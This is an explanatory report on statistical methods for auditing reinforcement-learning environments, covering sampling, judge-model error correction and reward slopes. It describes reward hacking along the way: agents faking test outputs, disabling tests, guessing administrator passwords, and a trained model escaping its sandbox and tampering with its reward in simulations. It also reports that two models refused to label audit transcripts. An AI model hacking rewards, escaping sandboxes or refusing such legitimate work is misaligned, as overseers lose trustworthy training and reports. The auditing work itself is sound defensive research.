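The 8% error occurred in only three parts of Anthropic's training mix. When a fault is concentrated like this, an auditor can improve the odds of finding it by dividing the suite into groups, called strata, and sampling from each one.

Sampling from every domain helps most when the affected group is small. Suppose a training run has 20 domains, and one of them supplies 0.4% of the episodes. If half the episodes in that domain are exposed and none are elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.2%, the same as the August estimate for Opus 4.6. A simple random sample of 100 episodes has an 18% chance of including an exposed episode. Drawing five episodes from each domain, also 100 in total, raises the chance to 97%, because five of them come from the affected domain.

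A stratified sample needs weighting before it can give an overall rate. In this example, two or three of the 100 sampled episodes would typically be exposed, an unweighted rate of 2% or 3%. Multiplying each domain's rate by its share of all episodes and adding the results brings the estimate back to around 0.2%.

Domains may be the wrong way to divide the suite, because a few faulty environments in a large science domain would be almost as hard to find as in the undivided suite. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. If that is right, sampling from each group's work would be more effective. If 10,000 environments share only 40 versions of the scoring code, people can read all 40 instead of sampling them.

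Auditors can also divide episodes by when they occurred. Redwood Research suggests paying extra attention to especially influential parts of training, possibly including the end, where the smaller Opus 4.6 error was concentrated. If an error affected 0.01% of all episodes, all of them in the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the episodes in that stretch. Auditors would need to sample about 300 episodes from that stretch to have a 95% chance of finding the error, compared with about 30,000 from the whole run.

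Developers may also want to read more of the environments where a mistake would do more damage. In 2026, Anthropic paused training on its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, then resumed most of it but kept some high-risk environments out of use until people could review them.

### Stopping early

Auditors who only need to know whether a fault exists can read episodes in random order and stop at the first example, without fixing the sample size in advance. This takes 12.5 draws on average for a fault in 8% of episodes, and 500 for a fault in 0.2%.

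Deciding whether a feature is too common requires a more careful stopping rule. The example developer could accept rubrics that reward needless caveats in 20% of environments but wanted to detect a share of 30%. Under the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the auditor keeps a running score. Each environment with such a rubric adds ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405, and each one without it adds ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134. The auditor objects to the suite if the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it if the score falls to −1.56.

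These limits give a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%. The auditor would read between 50 and 75 environments on average if the true share were 20% or 30%, while a fixed sample with the same error rates would need about 110. Some audits would still need more than 110.

An auditor who repeats a fixed-sample test as the sample grows and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 19%.

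### Reading for an aggregate skew

Readers can detect an aggregate skew only if they record what each environment rewards, whether or not they object to it, and someone analyzes the records together. Social scientists use a similar procedure, called coding, to turn interviews or newspaper articles into data.

The auditor first writes a codebook that defines each attribute precisely enough that two strangers would apply it the same way. "Encourages excessive caution," for example, is too vague. Two more precise questions are whether the rubric gives credit for a caveat and whether an answer could earn that credit when the source material contains no real uncertainty. The codebook should include examples of borderline cases, and the auditor should test it on environments outside the main sample.

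Readers should not know which result the auditor expects or which suite an environment comes from. If one environment in ten is ambiguous, readers who suspect the new suite might count its ambiguous rubrics as rewarding caveats but not count those in a comparison suite. That alone would create a difference of ten percentage points between two identical suites. The auditor can prevent this by mixing the environments, removing names that identify their origin, and asking about enough other attributes, such as answer length and tone, that readers can't easily guess which one matters.

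Two people then code each environment without consulting each other. If both find the attribute in 24 of 100 environments, neither finds it in 64, and each finds it alone in 6, they agree on 88. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so auditors often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Each reader marked 30% of the environments, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58. With observed agreement of 0.88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction matters most for rare attributes. Two readers who each mark a random 5% of environments will agree on about 90% of them, but their kappa will be about zero.

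High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because both readers may misunderstand a rubric in the same way. The auditor can estimate the error rate directly by adding some environments with known answers. If readers detect 85% of the rubrics that reward needless caveats and correctly clear 95% of the others, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two suites will appear as 8 on average, because these errors multiply the difference by 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.80. This calculation holds only if the error rates are the same in both suites, which is another reason to keep readers from knowing which suite an environment comes from.

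After the readers finish coding, the auditor reveals which suite each environment came from and compares the totals. Suppose the readers find such rubrics in 30% of 400 environments from the example suite and 20% of 400 from a comparison suite. The standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is more than three standard errors from zero. With only 100 environments from each suite, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

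This comparison shows that the two suites differ in how many environments have the attribute, but an aggregate skew also depends on how much reward is at stake. If each of these rubrics gives 0.05 for a needless caveat and the other environments ignore caveats, the average reward slope is 0.015 in the example suite and 0.010 in the comparison suite, a skew of 0.005. The auditor could calculate this directly if readers recorded how many points each rubric gives for the caveat, as well as whether it gives any. Scoring answers with and without the caveat measures the slopes more accurately, but it can take a far larger sample because the slopes vary so much between environments.

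Some imbalances appear only when the auditor looks at two attributes together. In the earlier refusal example, 800 of 10,000 environments contained requests in security jargon, and refusing was the right response in 600 of them. The overall number of refusals might look normal. An auditor who had recorded both the jargon and the rewarded response could see that the suite rewards refusal in 75% of the environments with jargon. But a random sample of 400 would include only about 32 of these environments, so the estimate would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. An auditor who suspected in advance that jargon mattered could treat those environments as a separate stratum and read more of them.

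Searching many combinations of attributes produces false alarms. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and if none of the pairs were related, about nine or ten would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The auditor can search for patterns in one half of the sample and test only the most promising ones in the other half.

Readers can detect only what the codebook includes. If nobody thought to record whether a request used jargon, the imbalance would stay hidden even if both readers coded every environment perfectly. Readers also couldn't code the number patterns from the subliminal learning experiments. They may also see a problem and decide that it doesn't matter, as some reviewers have done even with problems that a machine had correctly flagged.

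The rewards a policy receives may also differ from what the written rubric specifies. A grading model could give higher scores to answers with caveats even when the rubric gives no credit for them. Readers who coded only the rubrics would report no skew, so they should also examine some scored episodes. Even then, a difference of one or two hundredths of a point would be hard to notice, because a policy's answers usually differ in many other ways.

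## Can a model read the whole suite in people's place?

A model can read all 10,000 environments in the example suite, so its answers have no sampling error. They may still be wrong, and reading more environments doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in all of them. An auditor needs to know how often the model errs before relying on its answers.

### Defects that machine screens have found

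Most published screens look for defects in coding environments, where tests decide the reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write code changes meant to pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. Rajan ran each passing change and the reference fix on a range of inputs and called the task hackable if the two behaved differently. By this measure, 11 tasks (22.4%) were hackable with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with an average of 57.8% over three runs with the stronger Sonnet 5.5.

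The tests were the same both times, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the environments. A policy that improves during training may find faults that a weaker attacker missed. The rate also depends on the definition, and falls to 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 if Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. The tasks came from the start of the dataset and from 2 of its 12 projects, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole dataset.

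An environment that could reward a wrong answer may rarely do so in practice, so Rajan also examined successful attempts that developers had used as training data. One collection had 5,016 attempts, kept because their code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 attempts whose code differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as results in a different order. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model agreed on most of these and added others. Both models judged 6.4% of the attempts wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. No person labeled any of the cases.

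*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks for agents. Three models tried to pass each task's checks without doing the work or seeing the checking code. A judge model read the 4,848 attempts that passed and marked 75% as cheating. By this count, 409 tasks (22%) were hackable, including 47 of the 89 in the widely used benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task required setting up a virtual display with three resolutions, and an agent instead replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

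Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training Avalon-M1, but they found many kinds of fault only when the policy exploited them. During training, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 episodes for warning signs every one to three days and made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The most widespread fault, found in 60 environments, was feedback that revealed part of the reference answer.

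Some of the checks didn't require a model to read anything. For example, if many episodes end with exactly the same score, that score may come from giving the same answer to every input. In an environment that asked for a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 episodes scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input got that score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

Anthropic used model-based review to check all its environments before and during training, but people had to judge each flag and could not keep up. In April 2026, Anthropic froze environment changes. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of its production mix and rebuilt the code that runs the environments, while teams tested and repaired their environments. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

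To study the effects of such defects, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function.

| Audit | Material | Result | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, Sonnet 4 attacking | 49 coding tasks | 22.4% hackable | Running the code |
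| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | The same 49 tasks | 57.8% hackable | Running the code |
| Rajan, SWE-smith training data | 873 rewarded attempts | 6.9% wrong | Running the code, then a model |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym training data | 485 rewarded attempts | 5.4% wrong | Running the code, then a model |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 rewarded attempts | 2.3% wrong | Running the code, then models |
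| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 terminal tasks | 22% hackable | A judge model |
| Anthropic | Production mix, size unpublished | Over 10% flagged | Not published in detail |

The hackability rates measure what a determined attacker could exploit, and the training-data rates measure how often a wrong answer earned the reward. Neither covers the opposite fault, rejecting a correct answer. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

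### How often screens are wrong

Judge models do badly on some of these questions. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits and asked a judge model whether each test would work. Running the tests gave a clear result for 61 of those the judge had approved, and 30 of the 61 did not work. Fourteen failed on the reference fix, and 16 let the exploit through. In one run, the judge's verdicts implied that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one repair.

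Zeng and colleagues had better results. They hand-checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. If those had been a random sample, the rule of three would put the share of wrongly listed environments below about 6%. Their judge probably had an easier task, because it read what an agent had done, while Rajan's had to predict how code would behave. They did not hand-check the attempts the judge had accepted as honest, so the number of missed hacks is unknown.

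Even running the code finds only the faults that the chosen method can detect. For 40 science tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as scaling them or shuffling rows, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, although models attacking the same tasks had hacked none of those five.

Auditors can measure a screen's errors by running it on cases with known answers. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, built a set of agent transcripts with human-reviewed labels for this purpose. Hall and Thompson (2026) used it to test several models as auditors in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. Two other models,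 Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behavior is but unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught. For example, Anthropic's search for unauthorized access covered about 481 million transcripts, and a 5% false-positive rate on that many harmless transcripts would produce about 24 million false alarms.

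Anthropic tested the monitor that reads its training episodes on a varied set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. The hacks it missed included doing only the part of a task that would be graded and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it, both of which can look like ordinary work. Anthropic separately checks environments before training, but has not measured how well that check works.

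### Correcting a flag rate

Suppose a screen flags 10% of the 10,000 environments in the example suite. The true share of faulty environments depends on two properties of the screen. Sensitivity is the share of faulty environments that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it leaves alone. If θ is the true share of faulty environments, then

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

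Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated share of faulty environments is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 5.9%. The suite would have about 590 faulty environments. The screen would flag about 530 of them, miss about 60, and raise about 470 false alarms.

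Nearly half of these 1,000 flags would be mistaken, so people who review them may come to expect mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It has not explained why the reviewers did this, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

When faults are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. In the example, a specificity of 0.94 would lower the estimate to 4.8%, and 0.96 would raise it to 7.0%. At 0.90, false alarms alone could account for every flag, and the estimate would be zero. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only to 6.7%.

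The auditor has to estimate both properties from a calibration set, which is a set of environments with known answers. If the 0.95 comes from 200 sound environments, the uncertainty in that figure alone puts the 95% interval for the true rate at about 2.5% to 9.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval that includes this uncertainty and a way to shorten it by choosing how to divide the calibration set between faulty and sound cases. The problem is worse for a weak screen, because the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1 and the denominator is close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

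The correction also assumes that the error rates from the calibration set hold across the whole suite. A screen might detect 95% of broken test scripts but only 60% of bad rubrics. A calibration set of mostly coding tasks would then give the wrong correction for a suite of mostly writing tasks.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes the same assumption for 65,704 pairs of review comments, which a model had classified as similar or not. It calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs, because pairs from one paper are related. An auditor making a claim about a generator could resample templates in the same way.

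Comparing two corrected rates is harder still, because each has its own uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 calibration cases for each of two conditions, and its interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points. An auditor comparing two suites with so few calibration cases usually couldn't tell which had the higher rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

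A second method works for any numerical score, including a reward slope, and doesn't require the auditor to estimate sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. For an audit, the estimate is

(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N + [(Y₁ − f₁) + (Y₂ − f₂) + … + (Yₙ − fₙ)] / n.

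The first part is the average of the machine's score f over all N environments. The second is the average of the human score Y minus the machine's score over a random sample of n environments. If the machine's scores are too high by 0.004 on average, the second part will be about −0.004 and cancel the error. For an average, this is the difference estimator that survey statisticians have long used.

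Suppose a model estimates the reward slope for needless caveats in all 10,000 environments of the example suite, and its estimates average 0.014. People then carefully work out the slope in 400 environments chosen at random, and their figures average 0.004 lower than the model's for the same environments. Subtracting this difference from the model's overall average gives a corrected estimate of 0.010.

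The advantage over human reading alone is precision. The slopes have a standard deviation of 0.10, so 400 human figures would have a standard error of 0.005, barely enough to distinguish an average of 0.010 from zero. If the differences between human and machine have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.0025 and a 95% interval of about 0.005 to 0.015. People working without the machine would have to read 1,600 environments to do as well. (The machine's average has no sampling error here because the machine scored the entire suite. A claim about the generator would need a wider interval.)

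The gain can be much smaller for yes-or-no flags on rare faults. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by multiplying the machine's scores by a weight, usually called λ, chosen from the data to make the interval as short as possible. If the machine's scores are useless, the weight is close to zero and the result is roughly the estimate from human checks alone. The table applies each method to the earlier example, in which the screen flags 10% of environments and the true rate is 5.9%. Each method uses the same 400 random environments checked by people.

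| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 1.2 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight (0.52) | 0.9 |

The sensitivity and specificity correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the machine. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than that correction, and found the same in simulations. With the best weight, the 400 human checks give about as much precision as 720 would without the machine. This is a useful saving in human checks, but far less than the fourfold saving in the caveat example, because with 470 false alarms the flags poorly predict which environments are faulty.

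Prediction-powered inference requires human scores for a random sample of the same suite, so it can't rely on environments someone chose to check because they looked worrying, or on checked examples left over from an earlier audit. When people can't check a random sample, the older correction is still useful, as long as error rates measured elsewhere also apply to this suite.

The auditor must also finalize the machine's prompt before using the sample. If the auditor rewrites the prompt until the machine's answers match people's on those 400 environments, the two will differ less there than in the rest of the suite. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data like this makes intervals too narrow. Poor predictions widen the interval but don't make it invalid. The estimate also stays valid when the screen shares the generator's blind spots, as long as the people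 who check the sample can see what the screen misses.

The method will, however, reproduce any errors the human reviewers make. Reviewers who dismiss real faults as false alarms would lower the estimate, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. Where running code can settle a question, as it could for Rajan's repair tests, the auditor can use that result instead of a human score.

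### Low scores and the average

Anthropic's screen for power-seeking is the published audit closest to measuring an incentive across a whole suite. Its 0-to-100 scores were based on whether the environment encouraged goals that reach far beyond the task into the real world, and whether gaining resources, control or influence would help a model earn a high reward. The prompt included instructions to disregard the fact that the environments were simulations and to consider which habits went with a high reward and whether those habits would be worrying in a deployed model.

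If the screen was accurate, its top score of 18 and the clean manual review of every environment scoring above 5 are good evidence that no environment strongly rewarded seeking power. A few badly broken environments with very large slopes are therefore an unlikely source of skew.

A mild incentive spread across the suite is harder to exclude. The published results limit how high the average score could be. If 1% of environments scored above 5, for example, the average could be no higher than 5.13. But nobody knows how much reward a point represents. If one point meant a slope of 0.01, an average score of 1 would represent a skew as large as the one in the caveat example. Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks a satisfactory precise definition of a narrow environment to check against, and it has published no error rates for the screen.

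The scale also starts at zero, so an environment that penalizes power-seeking can score no lower than one that has nothing to do with it. Penalties therefore can't offset rewards in the average. Suppose a perfect screen for caveats gave one point for every 0.01 of positive slope and zero for any negative slope. The example suite, whose slopes average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10, would average 4.5 points. A suite with the same spread but an average slope of zero would average 4.0. An auditor who saw only the 4.5 could not tell that anything was wrong, and even comparing the two suites would show only half the true difference.

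Anthropic's manual review doesn't show how often the model underrated an incentive, because staff read the environments with the highest scores and those on which scoring had failed. They could have estimated this by reading a random sample from the whole suite, including environments that scored 0. If they had read 300 and found no underrated incentive, the rule of three would put the share of underrated environments below 1% with 95% confidence. Scoring the sample on a scale with negative values would also have let them estimate the average incentive and its uncertainty.

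The other audits measured defects but did not report which behaviors the rewards favored on average. Even if every hackable task were repaired, a suite's rewards could still favor caveats, refusals or long answers.

Defects can contribute to a skew. Zarov and colleagues found environments in which technical failures produced a reward of zero for work that deserved more. They note that these false zeros are related to what the policy did, so they bias learning instead of just adding noise. Suppose long and short episodes would both earn 0.6 on average without crashes, but crashes turn 5% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones into zeros. Long episodes then earn 0.57 and short ones 0.594, a slope of −0.024 that penalizes working longer. An audit that recorded only the number of crashes would miss this skew.

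The same researchers repaired 11 environments with badly designed rewards, including some that increased the reward for making more tool calls. They did not report whether the remaining environments favored extra tool calls on average. A model could estimate the slope of reward against number of tool calls in every environment, positive or negative, and people could check a random sample to correct the average. The auditor would first have to think of measuring tool calls, and then decide how large an average slope is acceptable, since some tasks require many calls.

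## What should the suite be compared with?

An average slope means little without something to compare it with. A sound suite of coding environments, for example, rewards persistence, because an agent that keeps testing its work tends to fix more bugs. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful attempts averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Part of the gap may come from stronger agents taking more steps, but most developers would expect a positive slope for persistence in a sound coding suite.

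In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks that were impossible to finish without outside help, such as fixing a bug in a folder the agent had no permission to edit. In 98.6% of attempts the agent saw enough evidence to recognize this, yet in 33.5% it continued until it ran out of steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests. The researchers blame training that rewards completion, although their experiment doesn't test that cause.

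The developer can set the intended average slope, b*, at zero for needless caveats. Few developers could name the right b* for persistence, but the auditor can take it from a counterfactual suite, which is a suite the developer could have used in place of this one.

### Candidates for the comparison

A comparison can't reveal a skew that both suites share, so the choice of counterfactual suite determines what the audit can find.

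| Counterfactual suite | What stays the same | Skew that both suites could share |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | The types of task, if the auditor matches them | Effects of the task types, the developer's guidelines and any common grading model |
| Written by another model | The pipeline, the instructions and usually the grading | Habits common to language models, and effects of the pipeline |
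| Same generator, reworded instructions | The generator, the pipeline and the grading | The generator's own habits |
| Same environments, one feature changed | Everything except that feature | Anything the feature does not cause |

A suite written by people lacks the patterns that a generator introduces, but it differs from a machine-written suite in so many ways that a gap between them is hard to attribute to any one cause. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that synthetic environments are often simpler than real problems and limited by their templates. Established suites also have faults. Zarov and colleagues found that one public coding suite revealed the names of hidden tests, another left the correct fix in the project's history, and a third included problems with empty descriptions.

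Comparing the suite with one generated by another company's model can hide biases the two models share, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Neither study examined environments, and the models are now old. If two generators did share a bias, for example favoring caveats by 0.010 and 0.008, comparing their suites would show a difference of only 0.002.

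The pipeline can affect a suite more than the model does. When Wang and colleagues tried different models as generators in the Agent World Model pipeline, the diversity of the environments hardly changed, and they concluded that the diversity came from the pipeline's design. An auditor who suspects the templates or filters therefore has to replace those as well as the model.

Rewording the instructions helps when the developer's request is a suspected source of bias. A request for environments that reward "careful, responsible answers" might produce rubrics that favor caveats, and a second batch generated without that phrase would show how much difference the phrase makes. *Envs-FORGE* compared its four generation methods in a similar way, using the same training for each batch. It measured benchmark scores, but an auditor could compare slopes between the batches.

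Changing one feature of existing environments gives the clearest evidence about that feature. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes only the tests in existing coding tasks, so that the tests contradict the instructions. For example, a test might expect a function to return 5 instead of 4. Chen and colleagues added 12 kinds of obstacle to 102 repair tasks and kept an unmodified version of each. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) independently varies 12 features, including whether the model's goals conflict with people's, across 11 environments.

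These three projects measured how models behave, but the design works equally well for measuring slopes. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that if researchers adjust an environment until a model misbehaves and then remove one feature, the misbehavior will probably decline whichever feature they remove, because they stopped adjusting at an unusually bad result. Similarly, an auditor who edits only the environments with the highest measured slopes will usually see those slopes fall, even if the edit does nothing. Choosing the environments at random avoids this.

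A fifth possibility is a suite that no language model wrote. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates environments by fixed rules and can check every answer exactly. Such a suite can't contain a language model's habits, but it has no rubrics for judging prose, so it would be a poor comparison for caveats.

### Measuring slopes on both suites

Whichever suite the auditor chooses, the procedure is the same:

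1. Name the behaviors to test, then draw environments at random from both suites, taking the same number from each type of task.
2. Run the same reference policies on both samples, with several attempts at each environment. A reference policy is a fixed model, so differences between the results come from the suites.
3. Record the reward for each attempt and whether it shows each behavior. Whoever judges the behavior should not see the reward or know which suite the environment came from.
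4. Within each environment, subtract the average reward of the attempts without the behavior from the average reward of those with it.
5. Average these slopes for each suite with a random-effects model, and compare the two averages with a permutation test.

Estimating slopes within each environment prevents differences in difficulty from distorting them. Suppose a policy makes long attempts 20% of the time in an easy environment and 80% of the time in a hard one. In the easy environment, long attempts earn 0.95 and short ones 0.90. In the hard one, they earn 0.35 and 0.30. Long attempts earn 0.05 more in both, but if the auditor pools the two environments, long attempts average 0.47 and short ones 0.78, because most of the long attempts were in the hard environment.

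Mehtiyev and Assunção found this reversal in real data. Across tasks, all 19 agents took 14% to 112% longer when they failed, but among attempts at the same task, the successful ones were longer. Comparing attempts within an environment also matches training with GRPO, which compares each attempt with others in the same environment.

Some environments will yield no slope because the policy always adds a caveat or never does. Leaving these environments out could bias the average, since they may differ from the rest. The auditor can avoid most missing slopes by telling the reference policy to add a caveat in a randomly chosen half of the attempts.

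A slope also depends partly on what the reference policy can do, so the most relevant reference policy is the model that training will start from. Repeating the measurement with a stronger model can show whether the slope is likely to change as the policy improves.

### Averaging the slopes and testing the difference

With only eight attempts per environment, each estimated slope is noisy. A random-effects model separates this noise from real differences between environments:

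estimated slopeᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

Here μ is the suite's average slope, uᵢ is environment i's true difference from that average, and eᵢ is the error from having few attempts. If the true differences have variance τ² and the error has variance sᵢ², the model gives environment i a weight of 1 / (τ² + sᵢ²).

Without τ² in the weights, an environment with a standard error of 0.02 would count 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 0.10. With τ at 0.10, as in the example suite, it counts about twice as much. Including τ² therefore prevents a few environments with very consistent rewards from determining the result. If the consistent environments also tend to have unusual slopes, even these weights will bias the estimate, and a plain average, or one weighted by each environment's share of training, is safer.

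For the permutation test, the auditor pools the sampled environments from both suites, reassigns the suite labels at random, and recalculates the difference between the averages. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference random labeling produces. If 1% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. The test doesn't require the slopes to follow a bell curve.

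The auditor must shuffle whole environments, since attempts at the same environment are related. If the sample has separate groups for coding and writing tasks, the auditor should shuffle within each group. For a claim about the generators, the auditor should shuffle whole templates. If the second suite consists of edited copies of the first, the auditor should randomly swap the labels within each pair of original and copy in each shuffle.

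### Comparing raw rewards

Comparing the two suites' rewards directly would mostly reflect difficulty, though it would be simpler. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in scores into differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of a suite's environments and 10% of the time in the other half, differences between environments account for 64% of the variance.

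Suppose two suites have identical slopes for caveats, but the reference policy succeeds in 70% of one suite's environments and 50% of the other's. With one attempt at each of 400 environments per suite, the success rates would differ by about six standard errors, although neither suite is skewed relative to the other. Conversely, if half the attempts contain a caveat, a slope of 0.01 raises the average reward by only 0.005, far too little to notice among differences in difficulty.

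Broken tasks make this worse. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments could be carried out. A low average reward on such a suite might show only that half of its tasks don't work. Broken tasks can also affect slopes, because an environment that always gives zero reward has a slope of zero. If half the environments in a suite are broken this way, its average slope will be half that of an otherwise identical suite with none broken. The auditor should therefore report the average both with and without environments whose rewards never vary.

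Studies that rank models can avoid the problem by giving every model the same tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyzes 54 models on 1,117 tasks, shows that a task's difficulty cancels out when two models attempt it under the same conditions. That doesn't help an auditor whose two suites contain different tasks, but difficulty still cancels out between two attempts at the same environment. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same principle by subtracting each task's average score before combining tasks.

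### Behaviors that accompany reward without causing it

Reward slope is defined as a comparison between episodes that are otherwise alike, but real attempts with and without a caveat may differ in other ways. For example, a policy that adds caveats might also check its facts more carefully, so the observed slope may come from the checking rather than the caveats.

The observed slope still matters, because training can reinforce a behavior that the reward function ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that an observer can judge from the text, one update changes the average level by

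ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the trait score of an attempt and ω is the attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a policy's attempts contain a caveat. If an update makes those attempts 2% more probable and the others 2% less, the covariance is 0.01, and caveats rise from 50% to 51% of attempts. The reason for the change in probability is irrelevant.

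To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about which answer another person had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test questions when at least half of the training hints were correct, but not when 25% or fewer were. The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes.

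A simple calculation gives the same dividing line. Suppose a policy guesses among four answers. When the hint is correct, following it earns 1 and ignoring it earns 0. When the hint is wrong, following it earns 0 and ignoring it earns 1/3 on average. If a share h of the hints is correct, following them earns h − (1 − h)/3 more on average than ignoring them. This difference is zero when 25% of the hints are correct and 0.33 when 50% are. As with the requests in security jargon, the grader is accurate but the mix of questions rewards a shortcut.

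### The editing test

An auditor can test whether the reward function itself responds to a behavior by taking a finished episode, changing one feature, and scoring it again. If deleting a needless caveat from a summary lowers its reward from 0.83 to 0.80, and nothing else has changed, the caveat caused the difference. In the arithmetic experiment, changing the hint while keeping the answer would leave the reward the same, so this test would give a slope of zero even where the observed slope was 0.33.

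In Rajan's editing test, a program corrupted reference outputs for science tasks, producing all 780 altered versions without a language model. Prose is harder to edit without unintended changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that a model asked to change one attribute of a text often corrected spelling as well.

They solve this by rewriting each text twice and comparing the two rewrites. In one test, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, but it had also fixed the typing errors, so the two-point difference was not evidence that the first letter mattered. A second rewrite, which restored the opening vowel and kept the corrected spelling, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly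 showed no effect.

This works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. Deleting a caveat breaks the first condition because it always shortens the answer. An auditor could instead replace the caveat with a neutral sentence of the same length. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

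The correction can change the conclusion. For several leading reward models, simply comparing long and short answers suggested a much stronger preference for length than double editing did.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used rewriting models from three companies so that one model's editing habits were less likely to explain a result. They found that, for political questions, a leading reward model often preferred answers with triple spaces between the words. The reward model also favored lists in how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of requests. A reward model's general preferences may not apply in the suite's own environments, so an auditor should edit episodes from those environments.

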